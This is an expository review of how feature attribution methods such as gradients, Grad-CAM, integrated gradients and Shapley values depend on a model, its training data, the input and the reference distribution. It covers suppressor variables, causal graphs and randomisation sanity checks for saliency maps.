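# Whether a model explanation depends on the model or on the data: causal accounts

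## What an attribution is computed from

An attribution is a set of scores, one for each part of an input, intended to measure how much that part mattered to a model's output. For an image, the parts are pixels or small regions, and the scores form a heat map, or saliency map. For a row of a table, the parts are the columns. An attribution method is an algorithm that produces the scores from a model and an input.

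Engineers use attributions mostly to check models. If irrelevant features get high scores, the model may depend on a pattern that will not hold elsewhere. This check works only if the scores depend on the model. But the model was produced from training data, the input is also data, and some methods need more data to replace features they treat as absent. It is therefore hard to tell whether a given attribution reflects the model, its training data, the input or the replacement data.

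Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give an example with photographs. They took VGG-16, an image-recognition network, and trained it further to tell doctors from nurses, using the 250 most relevant results of an image search for each class. The network did well on held-out search results but reached only 82% at test time, and its saliency maps were brightest over faces and hair. The search results were lopsided: 78% of the doctor pictures showed men and 93% of the nurse pictures showed women. The researchers added male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained. Accuracy on a more balanced test set was now 90%, and on the same photographs the maps moved to white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves. (They show the move on a few photographs and do not measure how often it happened.)

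These maps depend on the model, since a different network gave a different map of the same photograph. They also depend on the data, since the researchers set out to change the training set.

Suppose a model predicts pay by multiplying two columns, an hourly rate and a number of hours. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the bare product f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ as their running example and explain its output at the row (1, 1) with a method that compares it to a reference row. Against the reference (0, 0), each column gets a score of 1/2. Against (1, 0), which in the pay example is a worker on the same rate who worked no hours, the rate gets 0 and the hours get 1. The model, the row and the predicted pay are the same in both cases. Sarpong and Commey regard both results as valid because the two references define different comparisons.

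### Five attribution methods

The gradient is the simplest method. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) take the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel at a given image and use its absolute value as the pixel's score. For colour images, they use the largest absolute value over the colour channels. In a linear model w·x + b, the derivative is the weight w. For a deep network, the method amounts to approximating the network near the image with a linear function.

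Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient travels back through the network. Many networks use ReLUs, units that output max(0, z), and the ordinary backward pass stops at a unit whose input z was negative. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) also stop it wherever the signal coming back is negative. This gives sharper pictures, though they note that the result is no longer a true gradient.

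Grad-CAM is computed further up in the network, at the last convolutional layer. This layer outputs a stack of small grids, the feature maps Aᵏ, whose cells still correspond to places in the image. Selvaraju and colleagues average the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight αₖ, then add up the weighted grids and keep the positive part, max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ). In VGG-16, the result is a coarse map of 14 × 14 cells.

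Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start at a baseline input x′, for images perhaps a black picture, and add up the gradient along the straight line from there to x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. This method gives the two results for the product. The line from (0, 0) runs through the points (α, α), where the derivative with respect to x₁ is α. The integral of α from 0 to 1 is 1/2, so the first column's score is 1/2. On the line from (1, 0), x₁ stays constant, so the factor x₁ − x′₁ is zero and the second column's score equals the whole difference.

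Shapley values come from game theory and treat the features as players who join a game one at a time. If v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present, then adding feature i changes the output by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), where S contains the features added before i. The Shapley value of i is the average of this change over all orders in which the features can be added. A model cannot run with a column missing, so absent features are given values from a reference distribution. Researchers disagree on whether those values should depend on the features that are present.

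### Three routes for the data

All five methods fit one notation:

E = e(x, f, P), with f = Train(D, h, s)

Here e is the attribution method, x the input being explained, f the network, P the reference distribution and E the resulting attribution. A training procedure produces f from training data D, hyperparameters h (settings chosen before training, such as the optimiser and the learning rate) and a random seed s, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023) similarly write training, prediction and explanation as three procedures, and note that all three are deterministic when the seed is fixed.

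The letter f has to stand for the network with its weights and layers, not only for the function from inputs to outputs, because some attribution methods use quantities from inside the network. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation do this, so they can give different maps for two networks that agree on every input. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks which compute the same function get the same attribution. Integrated gradients and the plain gradient both meet this requirement.

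Data enter E through D, which shapes the model's weights, through x, which usually comes from a test set, and through P, when the method has one. The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM have no P. Integrated gradients with a single baseline uses a P that puts all its weight on one point, and other versions average over many baselines drawn from the training data. In the wage example, a P with weight p on the reference (0, 0) and 1 − p on (1, 0) gives the hourly rate a score of p/2, so the choice of P alone can move that score anywhere between 0 and 1/2.

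Even a constant baseline can depend on the data. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on images centred at zero, so an all-zero input represents the average training image. When one dataset supplies the training rows, the test row and the reference rows, swapping the dataset changes all three arguments of E at once.

### The causal graph

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows that form no loops. An arrow from A to B means that a change in A can change B. The graph for an attribution begins with the task T, the joint distribution of inputs and labels from which the data come. Arrows run from T to D and x, and also to P when the reference consists of data. Arrows run from D, h and s to f. The network f and the input x determine the prediction Y = f(x). Arrows run to E from f, x and P, and also from Y, because a method usually explains the class the network predicted.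 *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) uses a smaller graph with only the task, the model, the image and the map.

The arrows describe a computation. They do not mean that hairstyle affects anyone's profession or that longer hours cause higher pay. Sarpong and Commey warn that readers often confuse the computation with causes in the world. They add that attributions support claims about those causes only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state.

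Suppose someone collects published networks, each with attribution maps of its own test images, and finds that the maps for a chest X-ray network differ from those for a street-scene network. We can infer little about the networks from this, because the images differ too. The task is a confounder, a common cause of the network f and the image x that makes them vary together although neither affects the other.

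The notation do(·) distinguishes setting a variable to a value from observing that it has that value. Pr(E | f = f′) is the distribution of maps in the cases where the network happens to be f′, with whatever images occur in those cases. Pr(E | do(f = f′)) is the distribution that would result if someone installed f′ and left x and P as they were. On the graph, this intervention deletes every arrow into f.

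What separates the two quantities is the set of back-door paths, the paths between treatment and outcome that begin with an arrow into the treatment. With f as treatment and E as outcome, one such path is f ← D ← T → x → E, and another runs through P in place of x. A set of variables Z meets the back-door criterion if it contains no descendant of the treatment and blocks all these paths. Conditioning on the middle variable of a chain (A → B → C) or of a fork (A ← B → C) blocks the path through it. If Z meets the criterion, then for any map m

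Pr(E = m | do(f = f′)) = Σ_z Pr(E = m | f = f′, Z = z) Pr(Z = z)

The right-hand side contains no do(·), so observations are enough to compute it. Identification means that a causal quantity can be computed from the kind of evidence available, under stated assumptions.

In Yona and Greenfeld's small graph, holding the task fixed is enough to satisfy the back-door criterion. In the larger graph, it is enough only if x and P are fresh draws from the task. If the reference rows P are the training rows, there is a direct arrow from D to P, and the path f ← D → P → E stays open even when the task is held fixed. Holding x and P fixed blocks every back-door path in either case.

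The same things can also be described in terms of potential outcomes. For one photograph, let E(f₁) be the map under the network with the lopsided training set and E(f₂) the map under the network with the balanced one. The treatment effect of the switch is the difference between them. This difference is also a map, so a study has to choose how to turn it into a number. A researcher can compute both outcomes, as Karimi and colleagues stress, whereas in medicine nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the pill. The obstacle is the compute needed for retraining. Researchers who lack it and use existing models must assume exchangeability, meaning that which treatment a case received is independent of its potential outcomes. Random assignment of the treatment ensures this independence, but it may not hold if someone chose the hyperparameters out of habit.

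A mediator is a variable through which one variable affects another. When x and P are fixed, f mediates every effect of D, h and s on E, because the training pictures can change a map only by changing the network. An attribution that does not respond to the network therefore cannot respond to the training data through it. The prediction Y mediates between f and E, but f also affects E directly, because two networks can predict the same class and have different gradients. In one of the photographs of Selvaraju and colleagues, both networks correctly predicted "nurse" but the map still moved from the face to the short sleeves, so that change did not come through the predicted class.

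Two further conditions concern whether a comparison makes sense at all. The first, overlap, requires that every combination of values to be compared can actually occur. Yona and Greenfeld pair the usual task of recognizing handwritten digits from the MNIST collection with an artificial one, in which they delete the bottom half of an image with probability 1/2 and the network has to detect the deletion. Overlap holds for an intact digit, which can come from either task, but fails for a halved digit, which can come only from the artificial one. A program will still return a map for a digit-reading network given a halved digit, but that map concerns an input unlike anything in the network's training. Some attribution methods have the same problem. If the two columns of a table are always equal, the row (1, 0) never occurs, but Sarpong and Commey note that a Shapley computation may still evaluate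 the model on it.

The other condition is that a treatment must have one well-defined version. "Replace the network" does not meet it, because this could mean giving the trained network new random weights, retraining it on the same images with shuffled labels, or changing only the seed. Yona and Greenfeld mention that earlier work used the first two. Each version produces a different f′, and an attribution may change under one and not another. "Balance the training data" is also vague. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the class sizes constant, whereas deleting pictures of male doctors and female nurses until the proportions matched would also have shrunk the dataset.

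### Four questions

The question "does the attribution depend on the model or on the data?" divides into four questions, each with its own comparison. The table shows the answers for three simple cases. The first is an edge detector, an algorithm that marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture without using a model. Yona and Greenfeld cite it as a technique that makes attractive maps but is useless for debugging. The other two are the signed gradient and integrated gradients for a linear model with weights w, where the integrated gradients formula above reduces to wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

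| Does E change if … | Comparison with e(x, f, P) | Edge detector | Gradient, linear model | Integrated gradients, linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the network is different and the input the same? | e(x, f′, P) | no | yes, if w differs | yes, if w differs |
| the training data are different? | e(x, Train(D′, h, s), P) | no | yes, if w differs | yes, if w differs |
| the reference is different? | e(x, f, P′) | no | no | yes |
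| the input is different? | e(x′, f, P) | yes | no | yes |

In the last row, x′ is another input, not a baseline, and "yes" means that a substitution can change the scores, not that it always does. The gradient of a linear model is the same for every input, and the edge map is the same for every network. Neither pattern means "depends on the model" or "depends on the data" in general, because D affects the gradient through w, and x is also data.

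Integrated gradients show why no general answer exists. Suppose that an analyst fits a straight line to a table with one feature by least squares. The slope w is the covariance of feature and target in D, divided by the variance of the feature in D. Averaged over a reference distribution whose mean is μ, the attribution is

E = w(x − μ)

Every quantity on the right of E = w(x − μ) is a function of data. The slope w, which is all that the model contributes, is a summary of D; x is a data point; and μ is a summary of P. Suppose w = 2, x = 3 and μ = 1, so that E = 4. Changing w to 0, x to 1 or μ to 3 would be enough to bring E to 0. If we credited each of the three with the four points that its change removes, the credits would add up to 12. A product can't be divided into shares for its factors, just as the area of a field can't be divided into a part due to its length and a part due to its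 width. We can, however, calculate how much E changes when one named quantity changes by a stated amount and the others stay fixed.

Even the question about training data is incomplete until someone specifies whether P changes too. Suppose the analyst adds 2 to the feature in every training row and leaves the targets alone. The slope stays at 2 and only the intercept changes. If P keeps its mean of 1, the attribution stays at 4. If P is the training set, μ rises to 3 and the attribution drops to 0.

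An experimenter also cannot choose D and f independently. Any network accepts any image of the right size, so a researcher can fill in a complete grid of networks against images. In a grid of networks against training sets, most cells stay empty because D, h and s together determine f, and more data will not fix this failure of overlap. A researcher can change D without changing f only if two datasets happen to yield identical weights. Changing f while keeping D means changing h or s, or overwriting the weights by hand, but a network with overwritten weights no longer comes from D.

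A researcher can instead cross D with h, s and x, training a new network for each combination of D, h and s. Karimi and colleagues observe that applying a training change to one input takes as much computation as applying it to all of them, since a single retrained network supplies predictions and attributions for every image. Adding inputs therefore takes little computation compared with adding training settings, each of which requires a new network.

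## 2014: features a model needs that say nothing about the target

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they began to train classifiers on brain recordings. An EEG cap measures voltages at dozens of places on the scalp, and an fMRI scanner measures activity in many small blocks of brain tissue. For many years, researchers mostly related each channel separately to the experimental condition, such as whether the subject was imagining a movement of the left or the right hand. A decoder instead predicts the condition from all the channels together, which lets it cancel noise that several channels share. Many decoders are linear, with one weight per channel, and researchers commonly assumed that channels with large weights showed where the brain signal was. The gradient of a linear model is its weight vector, so maps of these weights were gradient attributions.

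*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013; published in *NeuroImage* in 2014) argues against reading a linear model's weights as a map of where the signal is. A weight can be large at a channel that contains no signal and small at one that does. The paper gives the example of a surgeon who uses such a map to decide where to cut, and so removes the wrong tissue and leaves what should have been removed. The same weights do no harm in a brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient, because the decoder only has to recognise the patient's mental state.

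### Weights and patterns

In their simplest example, one channel picks up the brain signal together with a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and a second channel picks up only the disturbance. Let the signal Y and the disturbance N be independent standard normal variables, and let

x₁ = Y + N, x₂ = N

The difference x₁ − x₂ equals Y, so the best predictor has weights (1, −1). Least squares gives the same weights, which solve Σw = Cov(x, Y), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. Since Var(x₁) = 2, Var(x₂) = 1, Cov(x₁, x₂) = 1 and Cov(x, Y) = (1, 0), the two equations are 2w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ + w₂ = 0, and their solution is w = (1, −1).

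Yet x₂ is N, which is independent of Y. Someone who has only x₂ can do no better than guess 0 every time, with a mean squared error of 1. With x₁ alone, the best prediction is x₁/2 and the error is 1/2. With both, the error is 0. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor because it is independent of the target but helps prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

The causal graph of the data is Y → x₁ ← N → x₂. Here x₁ is a collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) also describes suppression in terms of a collider. A collider blocks a path until we condition on it, the opposite of the middle variable in a chain or fork. Once we know that x₁ = 3, we also know that Y = 3 − x₂, so x₂ determines the target.

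Haufe and colleagues call a decoder a backward model, because it goes from the data back to the signal: ŝ = w·x. A forward model goes in the direction in which the data arose,

x = aŝ + ε

where ε is noise uncorrelated with ŝ. The vector a is the activation pattern, and each of its entries gives the strength and sign with which the signal appears in one channel. To find a, take the covariance of both sides with ŝ. The noise term vanishes, leaving Cov(x, ŝ) = a Var(ŝ). Because ŝ = w·x, the left-hand side is Σw, and so

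a = Σw / Var(ŝ)

In the example, ŝ = Y, which has variance 1, and the pattern is a = (2·1 + 1·(−1), 1·1 + 1·(−1)) = (1, 0). The signal is only in the first channel.

A suppressor's weight can be positive, and it can be the largest in the model. Haufe and colleagues construct two classes whose means differ only in the first channel, with correlated noise in both channels. The optimal classifier gives the second channel, the suppressor, twice the weight of the first. Without the second channel's weight, the correlation between the classifier's output and the label would drop from 0.92 to 0.83.

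They then simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, where they knew the true pattern. The weights of a logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with that pattern. Penalizing large weights, which some researchers had hoped would make the maps readable, raised the correlation to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty. Patterns computed from the same models had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern.

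Nobody knows the true pattern for real recordings, but physics allows a partial check because a local source of current in the brain produces a smooth, predictable field on the scalp. The researchers isolated five rhythms in five minutes of EEG from a resting subject. Each rhythm's pattern matched the field of a single source with a correlation of at least 0.96, while no weight vector matched one better than 0.56. The data come from only one subject, but the theory predicts this mismatch. The conversion has since become a routine step in decoding studies. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for instance, applies it with a standard software toolbox.

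### What the pattern takes from the data

In the notation e(x, f, P), the weights depend only on f, but the pattern also depends on Σ, which comes from a dataset and so belongs to P. For a least-squares model, the weights satisfy Σw = Cov(x, Y), so the data determine the pattern except for its scale. The pattern is proportional to Cov(x, Y), which anyone can compute without fitting a model. Haufe and colleagues note that this is a return to the older method of relating each channel to the condition separately. In their simulations, the plain covariance recovered the true pattern as well as the converted weights did.

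A model that ignores the second channel and predicts x₁/2 has weights (1/2, 0), so its pattern is Σw = (1, 1/2). The second entry is nonzero even though the model does not use that channel, because x₁/2 still contains half of the disturbance and therefore varies together with x₂. For the model x₁ − x₂, which does use the second channel, the same entry is zero. Haufe and colleagues warn of this effect and advise checking how accurately a decoder predicts before reading its pattern, but an engineer still cannot tell from the pattern which inputs a model uses.

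### A requirement on important features

Several members of the same Berlin group later turned the observation into a test for attribution methods. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a method should assign importance to a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a model may ignore a feature that is associated with the target. In the paper's example, a disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of a blood marker used to diagnose it differs between the sexes. A model diagnoses the disease better if it subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees a high importance score for sex may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

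To test the methods, they generated images of 8 × 8 pixels with the class signal in the upper left and lower left corners, and a strong disturbance unrelated to the class in the upper left and upper right. They trained linear classifiers on 100 such datasets at each of five signal strengths and measured how well each method's scores separated pixels with signal from pixels without. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a random pixel with signal gets a higher score than a random pixel without, and is 0.5 by chance.

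At the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, yet two common methods, permutation importance and LIME, stayed near 0.6, while activation patterns came close to 1. Permutation importance shuffles a feature's values and measures how much worse the model predicts. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs at points around the input and uses that model's coefficients as scores. Permutation importance even gave the corner with only the disturbance a higher score than the corner with only the signal.

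PatternNet and PatternAttribution did the same. Kindermans and colleagues designed these two methods in 2018 to extend the idea to neural networks. PatternNet follows the gradient's backward pass but replaces each unit's weights with an activation pattern estimated from data. PatternAttribution multiplies weight and pattern, so in a linear model a feature gets a nonzero score only if both are nonzero. However, the methods' maps of single images closely matched the average map over all images and barely resembled the image they were supposed to explain. Wilming and colleagues suggest that the statistics of the training data dominate these maps.

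After the benchmark, *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derived formulas for about a dozen methods on a classification problem with two features, one of them a suppressor. The table applies the definitions of some of these methods to the model x₁ − x₂ from the example above.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ (suppressor) |
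|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | x₁ | −x₂ |
| Rise in squared error after zeroing the feature's weight | 2 | 1 |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling the feature | 4 | 2 |
| Mean output over rows with the same value of the feature | x₁/2 | 0 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |
| PatternAttribution | 1 | 0 |

The third row is a simple form of a test that researchers often use to judge other attributions, in which they delete a feature and check whether the model gets worse. By that standard, an attribution that leaves out x₂ is bad. Shapley values can also give the suppressor a nonzero score, with either of the two usual ways of filling in absent features.

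In Wilming and colleagues' analysis, the methods that give the suppressor a score of zero all use the correlations in the data. A method without access to the data cannot do this, because its scores depend only on the model and the input. Suppose that in another dataset x₁ and x₂ are independent and the target is x₁ − x₂. The best model is again x₁ − x₂, but now x₂ is strongly associated with the target. For the same input, such a method gives x₂ the same score in both datasets, although the requirement is a score of zero in the first and x₂ is one of the two variables that determine the target in the second.

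### The model does use the suppressor

The obvious reply is that these models use x₂ and sex, so an account of the models that omits those inputs is false. Raising x₂ by 1 while holding x₁ fixed lowers the prediction by 1, as much as raising x₁ by 1 would increase it. If the second sensor comes loose and records only zeros, the predictions become Y + N and their mean squared error rises from 0 to 1, which is no better than guessing 0 every time. An engineer whose attribution gave x₂ a score of zero would have no reason to check that sensor. If a clerk enters the wrong sex in the medical example, the model subtracts the wrong normal level and may miss the disease.

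The reply also bears on fairness. A model that uses a protected attribute only to remove related variance from other features is still using it, since two patients with the same blood marker and different recorded sexes get different predictions. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) takes a different view, arguing that a high score for a protected attribute does not necessarily mean that the model "uses" it for prediction, because the model may only be removing that variance. The use may be entirely justified, as it seems to be here, but an auditor has to know about it before judging.

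The requirement has another difficulty, unrelated to suppressors. For example, a target could be 1 when two fair coins land differently and 0 when they match. Each coin is independent of the target, so neither could count as important, although together they determine it. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition considers one feature at a time and leave interactions to later work.

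Both sides accept the algebra but disagree about which features to call "important". Haufe and colleagues wrote that such weights are no sign of a badly fitted model and that the decoder needs them to filter out noise. Wilming and colleagues define two sets, the features that influence the model and the features associated with the target, and list x₂ only in the first. "Important" has to refer to the first set when the purpose is to check a model, and to the second when it is to find where a signal lies or what distinguishes sick people from healthy ones. The model may be unnecessary for the latter purpose.

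A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that would reverse the model's decision. Suppose the model decides by the sign of x₁ − x₂ and the input is (2, 0). The nearest point on the decision boundary is (1, 1), so the explanation changes both features equally. This describes the decision rule correctly, but it is useless as advice on how to change the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* notes that manipulating a suppressor, here x₂, can have no effect on the target.

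### From predictions to outcomes

Wilming and colleagues argue for the requirement because they believe that people who are told a feature is important take it to be related to the target. Published research offers some evidence that they do. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 papers, mainly in business research, that made substantive use of LIME or of SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values. They looked for places where researchers turned a statement about a model's predictions into one about the outcome itself, for example by writing that individuals with larger SHAP values for a feature are more likely to have the outcome. Other researchers used SHAP values to infer which smartphone features customers prefer, or what makes hotel guests satisfied.

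By the researchers' count, 42.5% of the papers took this step, compared with 16.1% of those in the leading journals. Human coders and a language model both classified the papers, and the researchers settled the disagreements. The exact percentages therefore depend on how they judged borderline cases, but the practice is clearly common.

Wang and colleagues then asked how often the step leads to a wrong conclusion. They simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 rows each, varying the number of features, the correlation between them, and the numbers of nonlinear and interaction terms. For each dataset they searched over several families of models, kept the one that predicted best, and explained it with SHAP and LIME. They scored the explanations on direction alignment, which is how often a change in one feature moves its attribution the same way as it moves the true outcome. They also scored them on strength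 alignment, which compares the trained model's ranking of the features by importance with the true process's ranking.

The explanations were often right on average, but the results varied widely. Good alignment required high accuracy, but some explanations were far off even for models that predicted well. Of the properties of the data, correlation between features reduced alignment the most. Alignment was also lower because many models can predict almost equally well while relying on different features, so the explanation depends on which of them the analyst trained. The researchers conclude that such explanations can suggest hypotheses about the data but cannot confirm them.

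These simulations are an easier test for the explanations than the two-channel example. Wang and colleagues compute the outcome from the features, so a model that learned the true function exactly would rank the features correctly. With a suppressor, even a perfect model has a large weight on a feature unrelated to the target, and more data will not remove that weight.

As a safeguard, they propose training several models of similar accuracy and trusting the explanations more if those explanations agree. In their simulations, agreement was associated with better alignment, especially for strength. But this check would not expose a suppressor, because every accurate linear model of the two-channel data has weights close to (1, −1). The explanations would all agree, and a reader could still mistake the heartbeat for a sign of the brain signal.

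## 2018: replacing the network to see whether its attributions change

Both sides of the dispute over suppressors assume that attributions at least reflect the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, checked this assumption for image networks with a randomisation test. They replaced a trained network with one that had learned nothing useful, recomputed the saliency map for the same image, and compared the two maps. If the maps match, the trained network's map can't help an engineer find a fault in that network, because a network that had learned nothing useful would have produced the same map.

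### Randomising the weights

The researchers used three kinds of network. The first was Inception v3, a large network that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The other two were a small convolutional network and a multi-layer perceptron, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. One version of each recognised MNIST digits, and another recognised items of clothing from a similar collection called Fashion MNIST. On the digits, the convolutional network was 99.2% accurate and the perceptron was 98.7% accurate.

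In the cascading form of the test, the researchers replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and computed the maps. They then randomized the next layer down as well, and continued until no trained weights remained. For Inception v3 this took 17 steps, one block of layers at a time. In the independent form, they randomized a single layer and kept the others as trained, to find out how much the map depends on that layer. They drew the random numbers from a truncated normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. A uniform distribution gave the same results.

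The researchers measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. Two were Spearman correlations, which compare how the maps rank the pixels, one using signed scores and the other absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the means, variances and covariance of two images in small windows. The fourth compared the directions of edges in blocks of 16 × 16 pixels. To learn what values unrelated maps would get, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

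Gradient maps changed when the weights did. The researchers also count Grad-CAM as sensitive, although on Inception v3 its SSIM stayed about as high as that of guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation maps did not change on any network or dataset, and neither did Guided Grad-CAM maps, which are the product of the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps. For an X-ray from a contest to predict children's ages from bone images, the guided backpropagation maps from a trained network and a network with completely random weights are practically indistinguishable.

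Integrated gradients and gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, gave mixed results. In their maps of a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks had become random. The correlation of absolute values and the SSIM also stayed high, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

### Shuffling the labels

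For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion MNIST training images and trained new networks on them. A large enough network can memorise such labels, and they trained each one until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images, though it did no better than chance on test images. They then compared each network's attribution maps for the test images with the maps from a network trained on the true labels. They explain the purpose with the example of CT scans: if an attribution stays the same when the diagnoses are assigned at random, it does not explain how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

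The gradient maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Many signs flipped in the integrated gradients and gradient × input maps, but the digit stayed easy to recognise. An analyst who saw only these maps could mistake them for those of a working network.

The weight test answers the question about the network, one of the four about what changes an attribution, by comparing e(x, f, P) with e(x, f′, P). The label test answers only part of the question about the training data. The shuffled dataset contains the same images as the original, so an attribution that doesn't depend on the labels might still depend on which images the network was trained on. Both tests keep the reference and the input fixed, so they don't answer the other two questions.

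The two results for guided backpropagation are not fully consistent. Training labels can affect a map only through the network, so guided backpropagation must depend on the weights to some degree, even though the weight test did not detect that dependence.

### Why random networks give recognisable pictures

Adebayo and colleagues explain the results with two models simple enough to work out by hand. If a linear model has random weights w, its gradient map is white noise for any image, while integrated gradients give pixel i the score wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). (The paper includes an extra factor of 1/2, which contradicts completeness but doesn't affect the argument.) If the baseline x′ is a black image, with every pixel zero, each score is the pixel's value times a random number. Black pixels score zero and bright pixels tend to get large positive or negative scores, so a picture of the absolute values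 shows the digit.

The second model has one convolutional layer. It slides a 3 × 3 filter w over the image, passes each result through a ReLU and adds everything up:

l(x) = Σᵢⱼ max(0, (w∗x)ᵢⱼ)

A pixel affects the nine units whose windows contain it, each through a different filter weight. The derivative with respect to the pixel is the sum of the weights for the units that are on, so it depends on the image only through which of the nine are on. In a region of uniform brightness, all nine units are in the same state, and the derivative is either the sum of all the filter weights or zero throughout the region. At an edge, some units are on and others off, and the derivative takes other values. Edges therefore stand out in the gradient map even when the filter is random. The researchers suggest, without proving it, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

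"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also compares the maps of Inception v3 with the output of an ordinary edge detector. The two looked strikingly similar for some methods, especially guided backpropagation and its variants. An edge detector often highlights parts of an image that seem relevant to the class, such as the outline of an animal, so a viewer who expects an explanation is likely to see its output as one.

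A network with random weights still has an architecture, and the architecture alone can produce useful features. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, an earlier paper by the same group (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), cites an experiment in which a linear classifier using the features of a random, untrained convolutional network misclassified only 2% of MNIST test digits. Maps that change little when the weights are randomised may therefore reflect the architecture as well as the image. Such maps could help someone study the architecture, but not what a particular network has learned.

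### Shifting the inputs instead

Some of the same researchers had already published a reverse test in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017). They change the input and the network together so that the predictions stay the same, and check whether the attributions also stay the same.

They add a constant vector m to every input, so that x₂ = x₁ + m. A unit in the first layer computes w·x₁ + b₁ before its ReLU. In the second network, the researchers leave the weights alone and set the bias to b₂ = b₁ − w·m. The unit then computes

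w·x₂ + b₂ = w·x₁ + w·m + b₁ − w·m = w·x₁ + b₁

Every later layer receives the same values in both networks, so their outputs and gradients are the same for corresponding inputs. In the main experiment, one network took MNIST digits coded from 0 (black) to 1 (white) as input, and the other took them coded from −1 to 0. Both were 98.3% accurate.

The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks. Gradient × input did not, because it multiplies the unchanged gradient by the shifted pixel. Integrated gradients gave identical maps when the baseline was the darkest value in the dataset, but different maps when the baseline was all zeros.

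Kindermans and colleagues then chose m to produce a particular attribution map. For gradient × input, setting m = ŝ/(∂f/∂x) − x, with the division done pixel by pixel, gives the map ŝ for an image x, because the gradient times (x + m) is then ŝ. They drew a cat as the target map, computed the shift, and limited it to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit remained visible. Gradient × input and integrated gradients with either baseline then produced maps that showed a cat. PatternAttribution was unaffected, because it takes its patterns from covariances, which a constant shift does not change.

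With integrated gradients, the maps differ because of the baseline. A baseline of zero means black in the first coding and white in the second, so the two maps compare the digit with different images. If the analyst also adds m to the baseline, x − x′ and the gradients along the path stay the same, and so does the map, even when m is the cat image. The researchers note that normalising the data to undo the shift would fix many of the methods, though they don't regard this as a general solution. Software often uses zero as the default baseline, so an analyst who recodes the data may not notice that the comparison has changed. The error would be harder to spot with sound or text, where the map wouldn't show a recognisable picture like the cat.

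The table compares the two kinds of test. In the last column, the Grad-CAM entry follows from the construction because everything above the first layer stays the same. The edge detector's entry does too, because the detector responds only to differences in brightness.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels | Uniform input shift, same outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | map changes | same map |
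| Grad-CAM | map changes | map changes | same map |
| Guided backpropagation | no visible change | some change, digit still covered | same map |
| Gradient × input | signs change, outline stays | signs change, outline stays | map changes |
| Integrated gradients | signs change, outline stays | signs change, outline stays | depends on the baseline |
| Edge detector | same map | same map | same map |

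The edge detector gets a perfect result in the last column, and a blank picture would too. Invariance to the shift is therefore useful only if the method's output also depends on the network.

### Signs and black pixels

Adebayo and colleagues had made a broader claim in their earlier paper, that random and trained networks give similar maps, both by eye and by measurement, for several methods including integrated gradients. Within months, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three inventors of integrated gradients, replied in *A Note about*. They trace the similarity to two choices in the analysis: taking absolute values and counting pixels whose score is zero by definition.

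About 80% of the pixels in an MNIST image are black, and with a black baseline they get a score of zero from every network. Suppose that two maps are both zero on a share q of the pixels and have unrelated positive scores on the rest. All the zeros tie for the lowest rank, and everything else ranks above them. This split alone produces a Spearman correlation of

3q / (3q + (1 − q)²)

which is 0.86 for q = 0.5 and 0.98 for q = 0.8. A correlation near 1 between the absolute scores of a trained and a random network is thus what one would expect on MNIST even if the networks had nothing in common.

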